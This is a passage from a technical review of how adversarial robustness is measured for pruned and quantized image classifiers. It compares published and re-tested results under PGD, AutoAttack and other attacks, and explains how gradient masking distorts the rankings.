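Piras and colleagues drew robustness curves for HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA on CIFAR-10 to compare them at budgets other than 8/255. They used FMN, the minimum-norm attack described earlier, and tuned its settings for each network on 2,048 images before attacking the rest. HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird typically only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA at larger budgets.

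A benchmark that tests only at 8/255 would therefore usually rank FlyingBird first, although it leads at almost no other budget. This could be a coincidence or an example of the overfitting to a standard budget described earlier.

The clean accuracies help explain the crossings. At 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, HARP has the highest clean accuracy at 83.4%, followed by FlyingBird at 80.7% and HYDRA at 76.7%. But HARP also loses the most accuracy under AutoAttack as the budget grows from zero to 8/255, dropping 38.0 points compared with 34.2 for FlyingBird and 33.4 for HYDRA. HYDRA is still 3.2 points behind FlyingBird at 8/255, so it can overtake FlyingBird only at a larger budget.

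The switch from HARP to FlyingBird is quite well supported at 90% and 95% sparsity, since FlyingBird also leads under AutoAttack at 8/255. At 99% sparsity, HARP leads by 3.5 points under AutoAttack, so the pattern isn't the same at every sparsity. HYDRA's lead at large budgets is less certain because it depends on FMN alone. A gradient-based attack like FMN could simply work less well on HYDRA's networks, and nobody seems to have run AutoAttack on them at a larger budget such as 12/255.

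### Published PGD scores and the AutoAttack re-test

Piras and colleagues also compared their AutoAttack results with PGD scores from the original papers. For three methods on ResNet-18, the sparsities match exactly:

| Method | PGD, published (90%) | AutoAttack, re-test (90%) | PGD, published (95%) | AutoAttack, re-test (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | 50.97% | 46.49% | 49.62% | 46.10% |
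| TwinRep | 49.30% | 42.93% | 47.10% | 41.47% |
| RobustBird | 49.09% | 43.35% | 47.53% | 44.60% |

At 90% sparsity, TwinRep leads RobustBird by 0.21 points under PGD but trails it by 0.42 under AutoAttack, or 21 and 42 images out of 10,000. Margins this small could easily be noise. At 95%, the order is the same under both attacks, though RobustBird's lead over TwinRep grows from 0.4 points to 3.1.

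The two sets of scores also come from different networks, because Piras and colleagues retrained every method. The drop of 4.5 to 6.4 points at 90% therefore combines the effect of a stronger attack with that of any difference in training. The training effect can be large, as their retrained versions of MAD and RST differed from the published results by about 5 and 15 points. RobustBird also scored 1.25 points higher at 95% sparsity than at 90% in the re-test, whereas its published accuracy fell as sparsity rose. That 1.25-point gap is larger than either margin between RobustBird and TwinRep at 90%.

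Comparing results at different sparsities causes a similar problem. R-ADMM's developers reported 47.0% under PGD at 93.75% sparsity, but the AutoAttack re-test covers 90% and 95%. Compared with the other three methods at 90% sparsity, R-ADMM ranks last on its reported PGD score but second on its 90% AutoAttack score of 43.7%. Linear interpolation between its two AutoAttack results gives about 42.8% at 93.75% sparsity, which would put it last again, just behind TwinRep. Its apparent rise from fourth to second may come entirely from using a sparser network for the PGD score than for the AutoAttack score.

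### Both attacks on the same networks

A cleaner test runs PGD and AutoAttack on the same pruned networks. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, did this for eight methods at 80% sparsity and ε = 8/255, evidently with 20 PGD steps. One of the eight is their own method, EED, which combines several differently pruned copies of one network. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

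| Method | PGD | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EED | 55.71% | 1 | 48.13% | 1 |
| HYDRA | 52.92% | 2 | 43.74% | 5 |
| HARP | 52.56% | 3 | 45.36% | 2 |
| TwinRep | 52.04% | 4 | 43.52% | 6 |
| FlyingBird | 51.62% | 5 | 44.41% | 3 |
| MAD | 50.38% | 6 | 41.27% | 7 |
| R-ADMM | 48.00% | 7 | 43.92% | 4 |
| RST | 41.01% | 8 | 18.38% | 8 |

Six of the 28 pairs of pruned models change order between PGD and AutoAttack, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.57. The top and bottom models keep their places, and all the others change rank. HYDRA leads R-ADMM by 4.9 points under PGD but trails it by 0.2 under AutoAttack, because HYDRA loses 9.2 points under the stronger attack and R-ADMM loses 4.1.

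PGD does not overstate HYDRA's robustness on every network. On VGG-16, HYDRA loses only 3.0 points and rises from sixth place to third, while R-ADMM loses 6.8. The gap between attacks seems to depend on the particular network rather than the pruning method, so readers cannot correct a published PGD score by subtracting a typical gap for that method.

On VGG-16, tau between the PGD and AutoAttack rankings is 0.64. On SVHN, tau is 0.86 for ResNet-18 and 0.36 for VGG-16, where HARP drops from second to sixth. The 0.36 includes an RST result that is almost certainly wrong, because RST scores 41.9% under PGD and 45.5% under AutoAttack, which should be practically impossible at the same epsilon.

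EED comes first among the pruned models in all four comparisons under both attacks. It stops adding copies once the combined prediction seems reliable enough, which could interfere with gradient attacks. But at 80% sparsity, Jung and Song measured 48.13% accuracy under AutoAttack with the stopping rule and 48.11% without it, so the rule is unlikely to explain EED's lead.

AutoAttack rankings agree much better with one another. Piras and colleagues re-tested seven of these methods at 90% sparsity. For each architecture, their AutoAttack ranking on CIFAR-10 differs from Jung and Song's on only one of 21 pairs, a tau of 0.90. Among the same seven methods, Jung and Song's PGD and AutoAttack rankings have a tau of 0.43 for ResNet-18 and 0.52 for VGG-16. Changing the attack reordered the methods more than changing both the research group and the sparsity. However, the two groups may have used much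 of the same code, since their clean accuracies on ResNet-18 are all within a point of each other.

### How much training runs vary

Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, retrained HARP and HYDRA, this time using the TRADES loss for both. On ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, HARP reached 49.5% under AutoAttack and HYDRA 46.8%, with standard deviations over repeated runs of 0.2 and 1.3 points respectively. In the 2024 table, R-ADMM, RobustBird, HYDRA and TwinRep are within 0.8 points of one another at this sparsity. If HYDRA's accuracy varied as much between runs there, its rank among those four is unreliable.

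The order of HARP and HYDRA on VGG-16 also reversed. In 2024 HYDRA led 43.8% to 42.8% at 90% sparsity. In *S2AP* HARP led 45.5% to 43.1%, with standard deviations below half a point for both. The dataset, attack and epsilon were the same, so the reversal must come from the change in training.

*S2AP* proposes a way to make the choice of which weights to prune less sensitive to small changes in their importance scores. It raises the average robust accuracy of both HARP and HYDRA at all four sparsities on ResNet-18. Most of the gains for HARP are several times the standard deviation, while those for HYDRA are between 0.5 and 1.3 points, all smaller than one standard deviation. The paper measures robustness only with AutoAttack at 8/255, so it can't show whether HYDRA still overtakes HARP at larger budgets when both use the same loss.

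### HYDRA's own checks with stronger attacks

*HYDRA* provides the best evidence for stable rankings. It tested whether pruning had made its networks look more robust than they were by running PGD with up to 1,000 steps, shrinking each step so that the total distance stayed at 2.5ε. Accuracy levelled off for networks at every sparsity up to 99%.

They also compared a VGG-16 at 95% sparsity with its dense parent. Raising the number of restarts to 100 lowered the pruned network's accuracy by 0.6 points and the dense network's by 0.7. Replacing PGD-50 with AutoAttack lowered the dense network from 51.9% to 48.3% and the pruned one from 48.7% to 44.8%. (The paper's text gives the second drop as 3.7 points, but the figures in its table differ by 3.9.) Because the two drops are similar, the dense network's lead changes little, from 3.2 points under PGD-50 to 3.5 under AutoAttack.

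A network and its pruned copy share an architecture, a training method and many weights, so their similar responses aren't surprising. The check is less informative about networks from different pruning methods. At 95% sparsity, HYDRA led the simplest method, which removes the smallest weights, by 3.5 points under PGD-50. HYDRA's own attack gap was at least as large, so the rule given earlier doesn't establish the lead. The lead is probably real, though, because both methods started from the same dense network and used the same training. The 7.6-point lead at 99% sparsity is much less doubtful.

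*HYDRA* also reports results at several budgets, and its method beats the simplest one at both 2/255 and 8/255. But the paper uses separately trained networks for each budget, so these results don't show how the ranking of a fixed set of networks changes with the evaluation budget.

In another experiment, they trained small networks from scratch with and without sparsity. At 75% sparsity, a network kept 92% of the dense network's clean accuracy. It kept 79% of the dense network's robust accuracy with training for a budget of 2/255, and 74% with training for 8/255. Sparsity therefore reduced robust accuracy proportionally more at the larger budget, but the dense network was more accurate in every comparison.

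### Compression rates at four small budgets

Networks without adversarial training need much smaller budgets. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, tested such networks with nine pruning methods, seven compression rates, four architectures and three attacks, each at four budgets. They report 3,048 data points, every one an average over five training runs. These are their PGD-40 results for a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after removing the smallest weights across the whole network:

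| Weights kept | Clean | 0.125/255 | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.57% | 74.61% | 68.52% | 55.23% | 34.77% |
| 1 in 2 | 86.21% | 75.00% | 69.53% | 56.88% | 37.73% |
| 1 in 4 | 86.58% | 75.23% | 69.53% | 56.25% | 34.69% |
| 1 in 8 | 86.82% | 74.61% | 67.89% | 52.42% | 25.78% |
| 1 in 16 | 86.01% | 72.19% | 62.66% | 42.81% | 15.78% |

The best compression rate falls as the perturbation budget grows. Keeping one weight in eight is best on clean images, one in four at 0.125/255, and one in two at 0.5/255 and above. Between clean images and 1/255, six of the ten pairs of models change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.2.

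Only some of these differences are reliable. The attacks on this architecture covered 256 images, so one image is worth 0.4 points and the standard error is about 3 points. At 0.125/255, the networks that keep one weight in two and one in four differ by less than one image. The decline of the network that keeps one weight in eight is much clearer: it is 1.3 points ahead of the unpruned network on clean images, exactly level with it at 0.125/255, and 9 points behind at 1/255.

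It is less clear whether the best pruning method also changes with budget. For l-infinity attacks, Merkle and colleagues describe the same pattern at all four budgets: mild pruning makes little difference, and heavy pruning does considerable harm. The norm matters more than the budget. Under an l2 attack, methods that remove whole filters did best, and some heavily pruned networks were more robust than the unpruned one. Among the filter methods, removing the smallest filters worked best for moderate pruning, and removing filters at random worked best for heavy pruning.

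They call the l2 result intriguing and ask for more research. They assumed pruning doesn't cause gradient masking, so they used only gradient-based attacks. A black-box attack on the heavily pruned networks would be a good first check on whether the l2 gains are real.

### Are sparse networks more robust?

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 review by Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, found conflicting evidence on whether pruning makes a network more robust without adversarial training. Guo and colleagues (2018) reported that sparse networks resist attacks better than dense ones until the sparsity gets too high, and Jordão and Pedrini (2021) reported that removing filters or layers improves robustness. But Wang and colleagues (2018) found that pruned networks did worse than dense ones under FGSM, and that both failed under PGD.

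Neither paper with positive results used PGD. Guo and colleagues tested FGSM, FGSM with a random start, and two l2 attacks, so their claim doesn't rest on FGSM alone. Their FGSM evidence is still thin because it covers one budget and one pruning method, as Merkle and colleagues point out. Piras and colleagues make a similar criticism of Jordão and Pedrini, whose main attack was FGSM.

The choice of attack matters especially for networks without adversarial training. If a strong attack reduces both the dense and the sparse network to about 0% accuracy at some epsilon, their true robust accuracies are about equal, and any difference under FGSM arises because FGSM overestimates them by different amounts.

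*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) again supports the claim, this time with PGD included. It compares a network at 80% sparsity with a dense one on PACS and OfficeHome, two datasets that show the same kinds of object in several visual styles. The sparse network was more accurate at nearly all five budgets under both FGSM and PGD, and its advantage grew as the attacks got stronger. The paper suggests that pruning smooths the loss and leaves an attacker fewer directions to exploit.

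The sparse network's advantage may have come more from its training than from its sparsity, because it was trained with the paper's own method while the dense network had ordinary training. Testing a dense network trained with the same method would separate the two effects. The advantage could also be partly due to weaker attacks, since FGSM and PGD both rely on gradients, which may guide them less well on the sparse network. Both real robustness and gradient masking could produce a lead that widens with epsilon.

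### Pruning for one training budget

In *Blind Adversarial Pruning*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks pruned with one training budget are robust at others. They gradually pruned small networks while training each on a mixture of clean images and FGSM images with a fixed perturbation size, then attacked them with FGSM at many perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, the training budgets were 0.024 and 0.1, or about 6/255 and 26/255.

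Accuracy was highest on clean images and at the budget used in training. At other budgets, it varied more between runs and began to fall at milder compression. Xie, Qian and colleagues conclude that such a network is robust only to attacks of the strength it saw in training. They interpret Guo and colleagues' 2018 finding, that robustness at ε = 0.1 was best with fewer than 2.5% of the weights left, in the same way. In the newer experiments, networks that sparse were much less robust at other budgets.

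Part of this sensitivity must be an artifact of the evaluation. With a training budget of 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked on clean images, dipped, and peaked again at an evaluation budget near 0.1. True robust accuracy never rises with the evaluation budget, so the second peak is a failure of FGSM, probably because the network had learned to classify the images FGSM generates, as in catastrophic overfitting. The paper suggests gradient masking as a possible cause, but only at extreme compression.

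The weakness at budgets *above* the training budget is more believable, and it agrees with Durgule's results on Fashion-MNIST. So the experiment supports only the claim that a pruned network may fail just beyond its training budget, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion.

Their explanation for the variation between runs is also plausible. Ordinary pruning removes weights that don't affect the loss on clean images. Some of those weights matter under attack, and whether they survive is a matter of chance, so two runs can produce equally accurate networks with very different robustness.

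To avoid depending on one budget, Xie, Qian and colleagues average accuracy over a range of budgets and compression rates:

$$\overline{A}(\Gamma,\Delta) = \frac{1}{(1-\Gamma)\,\Delta}\int_{\Gamma}^{1}\!\int_{0}^{\Delta} A(\alpha,\varepsilon)\; d\varepsilon\, d\alpha ,$$

where $A(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ is accuracy at budget ε with a share α of the weights left. The average runs over budgets up to Δ and over networks that keep at least a share Γ of their weights. It extends the area under a robustness curve to a second dimension.

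The ranking depends on the limits set for the perturbation budget and the share of weights left. On CIFAR-100, one paper compared ordinary pruning with its own method, which adjusts the size of the training perturbations as it goes, and attacked both with DeepFool in the l2 norm. With budgets up to 0.002 and at least 30% of the weights left, ordinary pruning averaged 49.1% and the paper's method 48.7%. With budgets up to 0.005 and as few as 3% of the weights left, ordinary pruning averaged 35.7% and the paper's method 40.9%.

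### Attacks made on the dense network

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, concluded that pruning neither helps nor harms robustness much. They made adversarial images by attacking a dense network without adversarial training, then gave the same images to the dense network and to its pruned copies. For a dense network $f$ and a pruned network $g$, this measures

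$$R_{f\to g}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(A_f(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where $A_f$ is an attack that uses the gradients of $f$. A white-box test of the pruned network would use $A_g$ instead.

The pruned network $g$'s accuracy under an attack designed for it and its accuracy under an attack transferred from the dense network $f$ are both upper bounds on its true robust accuracy. The transferred attack usually gives a looser bound because it was designed for a different network. Comparing the two networks under this attack therefore favours $g$, whose high score may just mean that pruning and retraining moved its decision boundaries away from those of $f$. That may be why Ye and colleagues, in work that Pavlitska and colleagues review, found a pruned network more robust than the dense one to transferred attacks.

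On CIFAR-10, transferred PGD images reduced the accuracy of almost all the pruned networks to below 10%, too close to zero for a useful ranking. The dense ResNet-50 scored 7.8%, and copies with 10% to 50% of their filters removed scored between 7.1% and 8.3%. The networks showed "comparable robustness" mostly because they all had very little.

An attack by Carlini and Wagner left much higher accuracies, but they mainly reflected clean accuracy:

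| ResNet-50, filters removed | Clean | Transferred Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| 10% | 80.6% | 71.4% |
| 20% | 79.0% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 70.4% | 60.4% |

The networks rank in the same order in both columns. This attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network it targets, so its images are close to that network's decision boundary and often fail to fool another network. Even the dense network kept 68.3% accuracy against images made to fool it, which suggests that the default settings Vora and colleagues used were too weak.

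The transfer test is relevant when a company deploys a pruned copy of a public model and an attacker has only the public one. But an attacker who suspects the deployed model was pruned can also prune the public model and craft attacks on that copy, so a transfer score from the dense network alone may overstate robustness even when the deployed model is hidden.

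## Can the same attacks be trusted on quantized models?

The same attacks can't be trusted on quantized models without changes. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, and rounding can make that gradient zero almost everywhere. A low-bit network may then score well only because the attack has no gradient to follow. Several published robustness advantages of low-bit networks have disappeared under attacks that account for this.

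### One rounded activation

Rounding the weights doesn't by itself remove the gradient, because the weights stay fixed during an attack. Activations, the intermediate values a network computes from each image, do change with the pixels, and rounding them turns their smooth response into a staircase. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues explain in *Breaking TinyML* (2026) that the derivative is zero on each flat step and undefined at each jump.

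For example, suppose a network has one pixel $x$, and its only activation is $q(x)$, which is $x$ rounded to the nearest tenth. Its margin is $0.44 - q(x)$, and it makes a mistake when the margin is negative. Here is what happens to an image with $x$ = 0.42:

| Change to the pixel | $q(x)$ | Margin with rounding | Margin without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| +6/255 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.004 |
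| +8/255 | 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.011 |

The rounded network has an adversarial example at ε = 8/255, but FGSM can't find it. The gradient is zero at the pixel's value of 0.42, so its sign is also zero and FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged. PGD started from the clean image doesn't move the pixel either, no matter how many steps it takes. A random start would land above 0.45, where the error begins, in only about 2% of runs.

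Rounding also changes the network's actual robustness. It removes the change of 6/255 but turns a change of 0.03 into a jump of 0.1. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) reports the same effect in a real network. Rounding the first layer's activations to 3 bits reduced the difference between clean and attacked images when ε was small, and increased it when ε was above 3/255.

### Ways around the missing gradient

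The straight-through estimator keeps the rounding when the network computes its output, but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. Lin and colleagues write this as

$$y = x + \text{stop}\big[q(x) - x\big],$$

where "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The value of $y$ is still $q(x)$, but its derivative is 1. In the example, the margin now appears to fall as $x$ rises, so FGSM raises the pixel by 8/255 and finds the error. The estimator follows the general slope of the staircase without showing where the jumps are. With $b$ bits and a range of 0 to 1, each step is $1/(2^b-1)$ wide, or 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.33 at 2. The approximation therefore tends to be worse at low bit widths, which makes low-bit networks look better than they are.

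Another remedy is to attack the full-precision network and test the resulting images on the quantized one. This also makes the quantized network look more robust than it is, just as transferring attacks from a dense network does for a pruned one. The bias is worst with minimum-norm attacks, which stop just past the full-precision network's decision boundary. In the example, a change of 6/255 fools the full-precision network, but rounding undoes it in the quantized one.

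Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack need only the output scores, but they can identify a helpful perturbation only if it changes those scores. Coarse rounding hides many small changes, so with a fixed number of queries, these attacks make less progress on a low-bit network.

All three remedies therefore tend to err in favour of models with fewer bits, so a result that shows the full-precision network to be more robust is easier to believe than one that favours the quantized network.

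### HYDRA's test at 12, 8 and 6 bits

*HYDRA* describes quantized networks as unsuitable for PGD because their gradients are discontinuous, and uses transfer and Square Attack instead. These are the results for an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, before and after pruning:

| Network | Bits | Clean | Transfer from 32-bit | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 12 | 82.7% | 60.8% | 64.1% |
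| Unpruned | 8 | 82.5% | 62.1% | 71.7% |
| Unpruned | 6 | 81.2% | 61.0% | 75.4% |
| 99% pruned | 12 | 73.1% | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| 99% pruned | 8 | 72.7% | 51.0% | 61.2% |
| 99% pruned | 6 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 65.4% |

The unpruned network seems to gain 11.3 points of robustness under Square Attack when reduced from 12 bits to 6, but it gains only 0.2 under transfer. The transferred images broke more of the 6-bit network's answers, so Square Attack overstated its robust accuracy by at least 14.4 points. That is more than its lead over the 12-bit version, so the lead is not evidence that the 6-bit network is more robust. At 12 bits, Square Attack overstated robust accuracy by at least 3.3 points, which shows how much the attack weakened as the bits fell.

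The transfer figures are also too high. The unquantized network scored 51.9% under PGD-50. A 12-bit copy should behave almost identically, but it scored 60.8% under the transferred attack, which was probably weaker than PGD-50. *HYDRA* concludes that going down to 8 bits lowers robust accuracy by less than half a point. That may be true, but these bounds are too loose to establish it.

The gap between pruned and unpruned networks is much steadier. The unpruned network leads by 10 to 12 points at every bit width and under both attacks.

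### An 8-bit lead of 76 points

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, compared full-precision, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of small networks for microcontrollers, none of which had adversarial training in these tests. On CIFAR-10 the result depends almost entirely on the attack:

| Attack | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, run on each network | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
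| Square, transferred from full precision | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

The 8-bit network leads by 76 points when Square Attack targets each network directly, and by less than 3 under transferred AutoAttack. AutoAttack's perturbations were smaller on average than Square's, so a larger budget doesn't explain its success. Square probably fails because the 8-bit network's output scores are also 8-bit numbers, so small changes in confidence disappear.

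Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients by changing the pixels slightly and measuring the output. On average, 70% of the gradient entries were zero at full precision, 73% at 16 bits and 88% at 8 bits. They take this as evidence of gradient masking, but also conclude that lower precision does move images further from the decision boundary. Part of their evidence is that the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels, needed an average l2 change of 1.38 on the 8-bit network and 0.19 on the full-precision one.

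Their own AutoAttack result undermines that conclusion. The transferred images had an average l2 change of only 0.17, yet they reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%, so most images must have been much closer to the boundary than the Boundary Attack suggested. The DeepFool result doesn't support the conclusion either, because DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack and rounding can easily undo its changes.

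Huckelberry and colleagues attacked the same kinds of network through a copy. They sent 50,000 images to the 8-bit network, trained a larger full-precision network to reproduce its outputs, and ran PGD on that copy at ε = 8/255. The resulting images reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 38.0%. The same procedure reduced the accuracy of its full-precision counterpart to 40.2%, and with 1,000 test images that difference is too small to separate the two.

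Huckelberry and colleagues' attack worked about equally well on the full-precision and 8-bit networks, while Square Attack and ZOO, another score-based attack, were much weaker on the 8-bit version. These results don't support their claim that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, which they base on other attacks doing better than theirs at full precision. In Costa and Pinto's tests, two attacks that see only predicted labels, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA, still cut the 8-bit version's accuracy to 6.5% and 13.0%, about the same as at full precision, though with larger perturbations. The 38.0% is also far above the true figure, since Costa and Pinto got below 10% with smaller perturbations by starting from the full-precision version.

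### Binary networks with oversized logits

Gradients can vanish in a quantized network even if it rounds only the weights. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studies binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. These networks often produce logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as in the model by Atzmon and colleagues.

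Their remedy is like the rescaling that worked on that model: it multiplies all the logits by a positive number β before computing the loss. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L = \beta\, J^{\top}\big(p(\beta) - y\big),$$

where $J$ holds the slope of each logit with respect to each pixel, $p(\beta)$ holds the class probabilities after scaling, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A small β stops the bracket from vanishing, but a β near zero shrinks the whole gradient. One version of the attack sets β from the average size of the slopes in $J$ and keeps the correct class's probability at least 0.01 below 1. Another picks the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image.

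These are the accuracies of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all without adversarial training:

| Attack | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 0.00% | 26.98% | 8.57% |
| PGD-20, DLR loss | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.57% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.32% |
| Square Attack | 0.55% | 0.41% | 21.45% |
| PGD-20, rescaled logits | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |

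Both binary networks have a clear lead under ordinary PGD, but rescaling removes it. The effect is even larger on VGG-16, where rescaling lowers the accuracy of the network with binary weights and activations from 78.01% to 0.01%. Using 20 restarts instead still leaves that network with 59.26% accuracy.

The DLR loss fixes the problem when only the weights are binary, but not when the activations are too. Square Attack is the weakest attack on the fully binary ResNet-18. It finds fewer errors than PGD, so a researcher who used it to check the PGD result would see no sign of masking.

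### Final accuracy and speed of failure in BreakingBED

*BreakingBED* measured how quickly pruned, distilled and binary networks failed under attack, as well as their final accuracy. (Distillation trains a network to imitate another one's outputs.) The researchers ran the 1,000-step PGD attack mentioned earlier, at ε = 2/255, on CIFAR-10 networks that had not been adversarially trained. They averaged five runs and counted a network as broken when its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing.

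Under both criteria, pruned networks did worst, followed by the original, distilled and binary networks. The original and pruned ResNet-20s broke within 5 iterations, the distilled one at 15, and the binary ones between 20 and about 60. A binary ResNet-56 of the XNOR-Net type had the highest final accuracy and was the only network that never broke.

Networks within the same group are harder to compare. Every ResNet-20 ended at or below 10% accuracy, so final accuracy hardly separates them. Accuracy was also checked only every fifth iteration, too seldom to separate networks that broke within the first five.

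Agreement between the criteria is also weak evidence of robustness, because both come from the same PGD run. If misleading gradients slow the attack, the network breaks later and may also finish with higher accuracy. *BreakingBED* notes that the straight-through estimator makes white-box attacks on binary networks harder, and that distillation at a high temperature saturates the gradients. Its binary networks also did well against two gradient-free attacks, but Square Attack's failure on the fully binary ResNet-18 shows why such results don't establish robustness.

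On ImageNet, adding just three PGD steps changed the order completely. These are some of the accuracies at a strength given as ε = 0.1, where ABC-Net is a binary design that combines several sets of binary weights and activations:

| Network | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.77% | 5.91% |
| ResNet-18, ABC-Net | 23.90% | 15.07% |
| ResNet-18 | 17.86% | 3.11% |
| ResNet-18, XNOR-Net | 13.16% | 8.84% |

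Three of the six pairs reverse, so Kendall's tau is zero. Accuracy was still falling at five steps, and it was falling more slowly for the binary networks, so the five-step order isn't reliable either.

The ranking also changed with ε under FGSM on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-56 XNOR-Net was the most robust variant up to ε = 4/255 and the second least robust beyond that.

### Defensive Quantization at several budgets

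Lin and colleagues used the straight-through estimator and found the opposite trend from Square Attack. With ordinary training, fewer bits generally meant less robustness. Their remedy, defensive quantization, adds a penalty during training that stops each layer from amplifying small changes. These are the accuracies of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255, by the number of bits used for activations:

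| Training | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| With the strongest penalty | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

The penalty alone adds 9.8 points at full precision, and quantization then adds at most 2.7. That small gain is doubtful because it was measured with FGSM. In a separate comparison at 8/255, a 1-bit network with the penalty beat an ordinary full-precision network by 53% to 39% under FGSM, but by only 4% to 1% under PGD.

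The PGD results at three budgets show another reversal, this time between training methods:

| Training | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial | 84% | 43% | 11% |
| One-step adversarial, defensive quantization | 87% | 50% | 22% |
| PGD adversarial | 76% | 44% | 20% |
| PGD adversarial, defensive quantization | 81% | 50% | 22% |

At full precision, one-step training leads PGD training by 8 points at 2/255 and trails it by 9 at 16/255. Defensive quantization helps both methods at every budget. But the number of attack steps rises with the budget, from 2 to 10 to 20, with each step of size 1/255. From a random start, two steps can't cross the full range of perturbations allowed at 2/255, so the scores at that budget are probably somewhat too high.

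Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures don't fully support their claim that their method also consistently improves black-box robustness, which would be reassuring about masking. Without adversarial training, the ordinary network had 64% accuracy and the defensive one 50% on adversarial images generated on another network with PGD at 8/255.

### Does the order by bit width survive?

For networks without adversarial training, the large leads of low-bit models mostly disappear under adapted attacks. The lead of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit model shrinks from 76 points to less than 3, and Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks fall to almost zero along with the full-precision ones. But Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in binary ImageNet networks that keep the first and last layers at full precision and rescale the others, and ordinary PGD broke these networks completely.

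A newer result probably has the same problem. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, report that 2-bit and 4-bit versions of an ImageNet ResNet-34 beat the 32-bit version at small ε under several attacks, including AutoAttack, but lose accuracy faster as ε grows. AutoAttack doesn't settle the matter, because three of its four attacks need gradients and the fourth is Square Attack. In another of their tests, with PGD-20 at ε = 0.03, a network trained with simulated rounding but without adversarial examples kept 52.6% accuracy, while its full-precision counterpart kept 3.2%. That much robustness without adversarial training would be extraordinary, so masking is a much more likely explanation.

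With adversarial training, Guesmi and colleagues found the reverse order, with full precision ahead by 74.5% to 68.6%. Gupta and Ajanthan's adapted attacks support that order. They tested four adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three of them with binary weights from different quantization methods:

| Network | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-20, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 62.38% | 48.73% | 47.17% |
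| Binary, GD-tanh | 56.13% | 42.77% | 42.14% |
| Binary, MD-tanh-S | 55.10% | 41.34% | 40.76% |
| Binary, BC | 53.91% | 41.29% | 39.35% |

The order is the same under all three attacks. The last two networks are effectively tied under PGD-20, but the full-precision network's lead of at least 5 points is convincing. Rescaling with a poorly chosen β can still weaken the attack. Fixing β at 0.1 raised the full-precision network's accuracy under PGD to 61.27%.

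Those binary networks round only their weights. For rounded activations, the best comparison comes from Lin and colleagues, who gave three ResNet-18s PGD adversarial training and attacked each both directly and with images made on a separate VGG-16:

| Network | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 activations | 48.90% | 59.44% |
| 2-bit, tanh activations | 71.03% | 61.57% |

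The full-precision network beats the ReLU6 version under both attacks, though by only 1.6 points under the stronger one. The tanh version leads by 20 points under direct PGD, but it misclassifies transferred adversarial images more often than direct ones, a clear sign of gradient masking. Its true robust accuracy is at most 61.57% and could be far lower, so its rank is unknown until someone attacks it with better gradients.

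## How should robust accuracy be reported across attacks and budgets?

The main figure should be the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack tried at a stated epsilon. Readers also need each attack's settings, the clean accuracy, and an estimate of how much the main figure would vary with other images or training seeds. Without these details, they could mistake a score like the 2-bit tanh network's 71% for a real lead.

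*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a long checklist for robustness tests. It warns against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers mostly neglected this advice and again overstated the robustness of 13 defences published after it. The paper turns part of the advice into automatic tests.

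### The threat model and clean accuracy

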